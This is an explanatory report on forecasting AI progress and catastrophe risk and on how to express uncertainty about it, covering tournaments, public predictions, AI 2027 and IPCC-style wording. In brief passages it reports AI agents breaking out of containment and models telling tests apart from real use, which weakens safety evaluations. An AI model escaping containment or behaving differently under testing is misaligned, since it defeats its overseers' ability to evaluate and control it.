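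The same problem affects the most striking number in Todd's post. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. The median was almost three decades too late, but someone whose median is 2054 might have given 2026 a 5% chance or a 0.01% chance, and the second would be a much worse mistake. Todd did give a probability, 7% by the end of 2027, and calls it "woefully off". It was worse than 50% would have been, though one surprise can't show that a forecaster is miscalibrated.

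### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected short-range forecasts and extinction estimates from the same people, so the two can be compared. Narayanan and Kapoor cite its extinction estimates in arguing against using such numbers in policy.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

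The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The medians below are from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

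| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts were not representative of their fields. Readers commenting on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend four months debating extinction may well take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

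By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that came about:

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
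| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were more confident in that mistake. Under the version of Bayes' rule in the previous section, a listener who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about the Olympiad should afterwards have been about 79% confident in the experts.

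Overall, though, the experts were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters on questions in their own fields. One reason may be that the experts expected fast progress everywhere. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. Experts also overestimated by more how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. Their better result on AI may therefore reflect special knowledge of AI, or a general optimism about technology that happened to match progress in AI but not in hydrogen. Neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

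The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards alarm or calm. So far, accuracy on the questions already resolved doesn't help a listener choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

The superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it has, which probably made their extinction estimate somewhat too low. Hadshar reports that those who also answered a survey after the tournament had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% in the tournament. In the survey, they put human extinction by then at 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts went from 2% to 6%. On the group's own figures, a superforecaster who now expects AGI fairly soon therefore has reason to raise the estimate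 about fourfold, but it would still be a sixth of the experts' estimate on the same assumption. Most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that one reason so few participants changed their minds is that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. That pattern could also reflect sincere belief, since someone can agree with a sceptic about the next three years and still expect disaster after that.

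A follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would most change their minds. These questions are a better basis for a future test than benchmark scores because the participants said in advance how the answers would affect their views.

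### Famous predictions

Forecasting panels rarely make the news. The claims that do tend to come from well-known individuals, whose record looks quite different from the panels'. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what the site calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five and counted one as correct, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The other four predicted too much too soon: Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists, Dario Amodei's about computer code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

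This seems to contradict Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Part of the difference comes from selection, since cautious predictions seldom get much attention. The rest comes from scoring, because the site counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right.

The next table sets out five public claims. They include a warning and a flat denial as well as predictions of progress.

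| Who and when | What they said | Confidence they expressed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now" | "Completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, but "it might be 10 years" | Missed: radiologists were still in demand in 2021 |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Withheld its full language model, GPT-2, over "concerns about malicious applications" | No probability; "not sure that it is the right decision" | Released the model that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |
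| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" | "I think" | Missed for code in general |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A scenario in which AI overtakes its human developers in 2027 | "One of many possible futures" | Still open |
| Gary Marcus, AI critic, on a forecast of July 2025 | AI solving famous mathematics problems was "pure fantasy" | No qualification | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

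Hinton was wrong about the timing and far too sure of it. He has since said that he meant only the reading of images, and that he had the direction right. That is a reasonable defence of his forecast but not of his advice, because a medical student choosing a career in 2016 needed to know the timing. Amodei gave a date but didn't specify whose code he meant. Later in 2025 he said that his claim had come true inside Anthropic. That may well be so, but few people who heard "90% of the code" would have taken it to mean code at AI companies.

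The GPT-2 case is harder to score because OpenAI was taking a precaution, which can be sensible even if the harm is unlikely. If OpenAI privately thought there was a 10% chance of serious misuse, nine months without any would be only weak evidence against that estimate.

Marcus was both wrong and overconfident about AI's progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in the field, and Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing", but argued that AI could not have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. It is fair to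 ask how much human help an AI can receive and still be said to have solved a problem, but it would have been better to settle that before the proof.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many colleagues dismissed the idea of an AI takeover by naming the signs they would expect to see first, including AI agents that break out of containment and AI solutions to Millennium problems. Now that both have happened, Aaronson complains, some people say that nobody ever doubted they would and name a new sign.

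Other denials were accurate when people made them but later became outdated. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster, recalls writing a year earlier that language models were no match for top human forecasters on questions about politics and society. De Neufville thinks this was probably true in 2025 but that AI systems are now close to matching them. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. A denial about what AI can do now needs a date as much as a prediction does, because readers will keep quoting it.

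### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, with one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race ahead. Unlike most warnings about AI, it makes many dated, numerical predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was accuracy, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios.

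The title of AI 2027 was easy to misread. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later or never. This forecaster's most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 75% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027. People still argue over whether the title will damage the authors' credibility.

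The forecasts then moved in both directions:

- **Around the start of 2026**, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- **In April 2026**, Kokotajlo's median moved to the middle of 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount.
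- **In August 2026**, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence, having added new methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue.
- **In November 2026**, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They were responding to an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI.

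Revising a forecast date is not a fault in itself. Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should already have made it, so the direction of a calibrated forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. The forecast's move away from 2027 and back again fits that better than a date that moves a year later every year.

The details of the AI 2027 scenario have held up fairly well, although early progress was slower than it predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd, writing in October 2026, puts it at 70 to 90% and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also gave the leading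 company a lead of three to nine months, but the AI Futures Project now thinks the gap was two months at most.

None of this tests the part of the story that alarmed people, in which humans lose control, because a forecast can be right about how fast AI advances and still be wrong about its dangers.

### Hedges lost in the retelling

Four of the five in the table of public claims were qualified, and at least some retellings of each left the qualification out. AI Forecast Ledger lists Hinton's prediction as "Radiologists obsolete", with a deadline of 2021, but Hinton had said that AI would do better than radiologists and had allowed that it might take ten years. Headlines said that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and left out OpenAI's doubts about its own decision. Retellings of Amodei's claim rarely kept his "I think", and some described *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive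 in 2027. These changes all made the speaker sound more certain, though five hand-picked claims can't show how common this is.

Altman's prediction is an even clearer case. In January 2025 he wrote that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year. The site's scorecard lists this as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" and marks it as missed. Strictly speaking, the prediction couldn't miss, because he said only that it may happen. Altman could reasonably object to the verdict, though a reader could fairly reply that a claim nothing could refute wasn't worth making.

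Revised forecasts can also be misunderstood. After news articles reported that the *AI 2027* forecasts had changed, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected "common misunderstandings" in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, showing that their estimates had shifted gradually. Even careful readers can mistake a most likely year for a deadline. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people worried about AI reconsider their focus on doom if the world felt much the same by January 2028. A commenter objected that most people with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 more likely and did not expect anything terrible by 2028.

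In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters" on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, and that the institute put this caveat too deep in a social media thread for most people to see. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but its point about placement is sound, because people who read only the first post in a thread will miss a caveat in a later one.

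## Which words and numbers convey uncertainty about AI risk best?

The experiments support printing a number or range beside any probability word and adding a plain sentence about how good the evidence is. When probability words appear alone, readers disagree widely about what they mean, and official scales have few words for the very small probabilities that come up in arguments about AI catastrophe. The experiments used statements about climate and health, so they are a better guide to how people read "very likely" than to how they would react to a warning about AI.

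### What readers think "very likely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group had no help, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

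| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without a range | Median reading with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Participants' answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without a range, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability, and 64% of participants put at least some of the terms in the wrong order.

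Letting people look up the definitions helped only a little. Printing a range beside the word reduced the share of estimates outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%. The comparison wasn't fully randomized, because the first 79 volunteers could only be assigned to the groups that saw no ranges.

A much larger study, summarised in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses across 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu's university, Fordham, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numerical ranges doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms and made readings more similar across languages. This similarity matters for an international body, since Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) had found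 considerable differences between cultures.

Another option is to change the definitions to match how people already use the words. Budescu describes a set of definitions based on Americans' everyday usage. About 40% of British and Australian answers were consistent with these definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But some of that improvement comes from using wider probability ranges. If "very likely" covered a wider range, more readers would understand it correctly, but they would learn less from it.

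Vague descriptions of events also cause confusion. The IPCC called a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation very unlikely, and Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt as well as about what "very unlikely" means. "An AI catastrophe is very unlikely" has both problems, and adding "below 10%" clarifies the probability but not what counts as a catastrophe.

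### Single numbers and ranges

A number can't be misread in the way that "likely" can, but people may misunderstand where it came from. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of an investment strategist who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by the middle of the century. The figure was the strategist's degree of belief, but an ordinary viewer would probably have taken it for an estimate of how often such things happen. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* adds that routinely asking people for off-the-cuff figures makes the figures seem more important than they are, and advises against stating a p(doom) more precisely than one has good reason to.

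A range can make an estimate look less exact, provided the speaker explains what the range covers. "Between 2% and 30%" might describe the spread of opinion among experts, or how far one expert's credence could move with better evidence. Suppose two advisers both give a 10% chance that a new model would help criminals attack a power grid. One thinks another year of research might move the figure to between 9% and 11%, while the other thinks it might move to anywhere between 2% and 30%. A minister who had to decide today could treat the two estimates alike, but one who could wait would have much more reason to pay for the research in the second case.

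Readers notice how wide a range is. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw the official range for "very likely" thought the phrase was meant to cover about 23 percentage points, while those who saw a narrower range thought it was meant to cover 11. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the range to the evidence, so that one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)".

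### How the IPCC separates confidence from likelihood

A range still says little about the quality of the evidence. The IPCC deals with this by having its authors make two separate judgements. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), a team of authors works roughly as follows:

1. Before any discussion, each author may write down an individual view of how uncertain the finding is, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.
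2. The team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. Where those ratings are good enough, the team combines them into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high".
4. If confidence is high or very high and the team can put a number on the uncertainty, it adds a likelihood term such as "very likely" or, better, a range or a full probability distribution.
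5. The team explains in the text how it reached its judgement.

Confidence here is a judgement about indirect uncertainty, not a probability. A team could have high confidence that something is very unlikely, meaning it has good evidence for a probability below 10%.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. The same warning would apply to anyone who says "50/50" about AI because nobody can tell what will happen. They advise authors to consider stating both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

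An IPCC-style panel couldn't give a probability for most claims about AI catastrophe, because the IPCC's guidance rules out even a level of confidence when the processes behind an outcome are poorly understood. The panel could still report "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what the outcome depends on. This keeps it from lending its authority to a guess, but leaves a government with no idea whether the panel's members privately think the risk is 10% or 0.01%. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognise that unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal, and encourage report authors to describe them in words when they can't supply numbers.

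A panel could say more by judging a cause and its effect separately, as the guidance suggests when one finding depends on another. For example, researchers might have little idea whether AI systems will escape their developers' control but be fairly confident that the damage would be severe if they did.

### The American intelligence standard

American intelligence agencies adopted a similar system after their flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require checks on how analysts express uncertainty. The resulting standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, dates from 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and has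 amended it since.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has analysts choose a likelihood word from a fixed list. If they also state their level of confidence in the judgement, they must do so in a separate sentence. They then explain what causes the uncertainty, which assumptions the judgement depends on and, where appropriate, which developments would change it. If the judgement differs from their agency's last one, they must say so. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

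A hypothetical assessment of an AI risk might read: "It is unlikely (20–45%) that criminals will use AI to shut down a national power grid by 2030. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on two laboratory exercises. A successful attack on a regional grid would lead us to raise the estimate." The assessment states likelihood and confidence in separate sentences because many readers would take "we have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that the analysts expected an attack.

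The intelligence scale and the IPCC's use several of the same words for different probabilities:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | "Almost no chance" or "remote", 1–5% |

American intelligence analysts would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely," while climate scientists would call it "about as likely as not." If an AI report used these terms without numbers, readers would have to guess which scale applied.

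Neither scale works well for catastrophes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The intelligence scale describes 3% as "almost no chance", though it means a one-in-33 chance that nearly everyone dies, and has no term for 0.38%. The IPCC's scale describes 3% as "very unlikely", but the median reader in the 2009 experiment took that phrase to mean 33% when no range appeared beside it. Citing earlier research, Budescu and colleagues also note that people may read the same word differently depending on how bad the event is. Speakers should therefore give the number when they discuss extinction risk, whatever word they use with it.

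### Telling people how good the evidence is

Both systems rely on readers understanding a rating of the evidence. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the United States and Norway. Participants read summaries of a real trial of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching Covid-19. Some summaries described the overall uncertainty in plain language, some described it in the standard wording of GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, and some omitted it. The researchers then checked whether participants understood how uncertain the benefit was.

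| How the summary described the uncertainty | Correct, United States | Correct, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language did best in both countries, though nearly two thirds of American readers still got it wrong. Each percentage comes from a group of about 70 to 100 people, so the gap between 33% and 37% means little. Some summaries also included a margin of error. Between 21% and 36% of the people who saw it understood how precise the result was, compared with 4% or fewer of those who didn't and so had little information to judge by.

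If GRADE's carefully chosen wording worked no better than saying nothing in Norway, a phrase like "medium confidence" probably won't mean much to the public either. But leaving out the quality of the evidence misleads people. Holst and colleagues cite two trials in which people tended to assume the evidence was good unless told otherwise. Learning that it was poor lowered their trust (see the next section). The company in the hypothetical novice trial described earlier could say, "We tested forty people, nobody has repeated the trial, and a real attempt might go differently."

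### Belief and plausibility

A speaker may give a number and describe the evidence without saying how much evidence there is on each side. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes also reporting two figures from evidence theory, an alternative to ordinary probability. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the difference between the two figures represents ignorance.

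In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. What can you say about the chance of rolling a star?

- **Belief is 1/6, or about 17%**, because you know of only one star.
- **Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%**, because only two sides are certainly blank and all three unknown sides might have stars.
- **Probability is 1/3, or about 33%**, if you assume that the unknown sides resemble the ones you have seen.

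Evidence for a star therefore accounts for 1/6 of the die, evidence against it for 2/6, and ignorance for 3/6. Lohn writes this as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] and calculates the probability of a star by dividing the first figure by the sum of the first two.

Applied to AI, the same method shows how much a single p(doom) can hide. Lohn takes a 25% estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 and gives several accounts of what the person might mean:

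| What "25%" might mean | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is well understood, and extinction is a one-in-four chance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| There is hardly any evidence either way | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| There is some evidence for extinction and none against it | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

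A government might respond to the second by funding research, since almost any good study would add to what people know. In the third, the person is using the language of probability to describe how strong the case for extinction is, rather than stating a probability.

The method could also help show where forecasters disagree. Lohn compares worried forecasters who put the risk at 25% with sceptics who put it at 0.1%. Mathematically, both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005 and disagree only about the evidence against extinction, which the sceptics would put at about 0.5 and the worried group at 0.0015. Lohn doubts this happened. The worried forecasters were impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, so they presumably saw more evidence for extinction as well.

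What experts mean also affects how to combine their views. Suppose one expert is 15% sure of a catastrophe and another, independently, is 20% sure. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32, because two separate pieces of evidence point the same way. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the most common rule gives a combined Belief of only 0.04. The first figure is eight times the second, but interviewers rarely ask experts which they mean. Independence is also a strong assumption for AI, where experts have mostly read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a different method that is closer to averaging.

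Much still depends on judgement, because nobody knows how to divide the evidence about AI into sixths, like the sides of a die, let alone how to arrive at 0.996. Even the die's probability depends on an assumption about the unknown sides. Someone who expected half of them to have stars would put the chance at 5/12, or about 42%. In the case with hardly any evidence either way, the same assumption would turn 25% into about 50%. Lohn accepts that these figures are attempts "to quantify the unknowable", that different rules for combining them can give strange results, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

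It is also hard to hold a speaker accountable for reporting a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, because almost no outcome could contradict the pair and the Brier score can't grade it. The public may also hear "99.7% plausible" as "almost certain". Lohn notes that high plausibility figures might push governments to act more aggressively, but offers no experiment on how people would understand them.

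The most useful part of Lohn's proposal needs no new mathematics. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can answer both added questions in ordinary sentences, and anyone who wants to check their forecasts against outcomes can still use the probability.

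### Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out

AI institutions mostly convey uncertainty in words rather than numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with the help of over 100 experts, is the nearest thing the field has to an IPCC report. It is for policymakers facing an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

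Bengio and colleagues describe harms that are already happening in careful wording, much like the IPCC's. They write that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

The wording about the future is looser. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This is close to how Lohn uses the word, since the evidence rules out none of these, but the summary doesn't say which is most likely. The statement allowed for the speed-up that METR estimated in November 2026, but it would have been just as correct if progress had stopped. For this edition, the team did try to be more specific by drawing on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

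The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, which published its preliminary report in July 2026. The United Nations (2026) said at the time that governments were making important decisions about AI "under great uncertainty". The panel's first full report is due in 2027, so it has time to choose a scale for expressing uncertainty and print the numbers beside the words.

AI companies face the dilemma whenever they release a model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it hadn't established that the model was capable enough to require them but could no longer clearly rule this out. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.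 Bengio and colleagues used similar wording in February 2026, writing that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 after testing "could not rule out the possibility" of meaningful help to novices.

With this wording, the decision to act does not depend on certainty about the danger. As with GPT-2, a precaution can be sensible even if the harm is unlikely. If safeguards would prevent a harm 100 times as great as the burden they impose, they are worth having whenever the probability of that harm is above 1%.

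But "cannot rule out" is a weak statement. A company's evaluators might assign 0.15 to the evidence that a model gives novices real help, 0.35 to the evidence that it doesn't, and 0.5 to ignorance, which makes the Plausibility of real help 0.65. For another model, they might assign 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, which makes the Plausibility 0.06. The company could truthfully say of both models that it can't rule out the danger. A listener who hears only that phrase and news of special safeguards may guess that the probability is high, as the technology experts seem to have done when they saw how worried their colleagues were about avian flu.

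The phrase also needs a test that could make it false. Hardly anything about a new model can be ruled out completely, so a company should say in advance which results would be enough to rule a danger out. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, which are an obvious place to say this. Ruling out a danger may be getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. If that continues, companies may find that they can't rule out the danger for any powerful new model, and listeners will no longer be able to tell from the phrase which models are more worrying.

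A fuller statement would give the probability, the strength of the evidence and the threshold for action separately. For example, a company might write (the figures are invented): "We think there is about a 30% chance that this model would substantially help a novice to make a biological weapon. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small trial with harmless materials. We add these safeguards whenever the chance is above 5%, and we would remove them if two independent trials found no benefit to novices." Outsiders could then dispute the 30% estimate without disputing the safeguards, or accept the estimate and argue that 5% is the wrong threshold.

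## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust at the moment it is said?

In most experiments, people who read a claim with its uncertainty trust the speaker about as much as people who read the claim alone. They often trust the claim itself slightly less, which is reasonable because they know it is uncertain. The exceptions depend on the kind of uncertainty the speaker admits and on what the audience already believes. These experiments measure trust before anyone knows whether the claim was right, and trust can change once a confident claim turns out to be wrong (see the next section).

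### No overall effect in 28 studies

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies in which some people read a message that admitted uncertainty and others read one that didn't. They found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually showed no significant effect.

A single experiment can easily miss a small effect. Researchers usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how much they vary. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. It means that a random member of the more trusting group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time. An experiment needs almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting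 an effect of that size. The pooled result is therefore better evidence than the count of 23.

Dries and colleagues criticize how the field designs its experiments. The two messages should differ only in uncertainty, and the control message should contain none. Only seven of the 28 studies had no major flaw of this kind, and those seven also showed no overall effect. *How to reliably report uncertain data* (KFi, 2026), a summary of the meta-analysis for journalists, counts 18 studies whose control messages contained words such as "about" or "maybe", and nine that changed how complex the text was or added unrelated information. When both groups read a hedge, the experiment compares more uncertainty with less, so it may understate the effect of admitting any.

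Control messages also differed in whether they expressed certainty or just didn't mention uncertainty. For example, an AI company could say "our model gives novices no useful help with weapons" and stop there, or it could add "we are certain of it." A company deciding whether to add a caveat needs experiments that compare the caveat with not mentioning uncertainty, rather than with a declaration of certainty.

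Of the 28 studies, 27 used invented texts and 15 didn't specify who was speaking. This is the most serious problem in applying their results to AI. People can hardly lose much trust in an anonymous official, but they already have opinions about OpenAI or their own government. Those opinions might make a single caveat matter less, or might lead hostile listeners to use it against the speaker.

### Ranges and vague caveats

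The wording of an admission of uncertainty makes some difference to trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in all. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text cited an official report that estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group read only that estimate, another also read a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

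Across the three topics, people who saw only the figure rated their trust in the report's writers at 4.55 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.58 for those who saw a range and 4.19 for those who saw the vague caveat. In the next three experiments, neither a range nor the caveat significantly lowered trust in the source. But those experiments divided people among many versions of the text, and the third had only about 150 people per version, too few to reliably detect an effect much smaller than 0.3. When van der Bles and colleagues combined the four experiments, they again found that the vague caveat slightly lowered trust.

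Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, made the same comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others read that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with giving the 17% figure alone.

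| Experiments | Trust in | Effect of a range | Effect of a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four pooled | The number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| | The source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | The number | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| | The source | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.09 |

All the losses of trust in the source are small, and the vague caveat causes the larger ones. It reduces trust in the number more than trust in the source. That may be reasonable, because someone who assumed the unemployment figure was exact should rely on it less after learning that it isn't.

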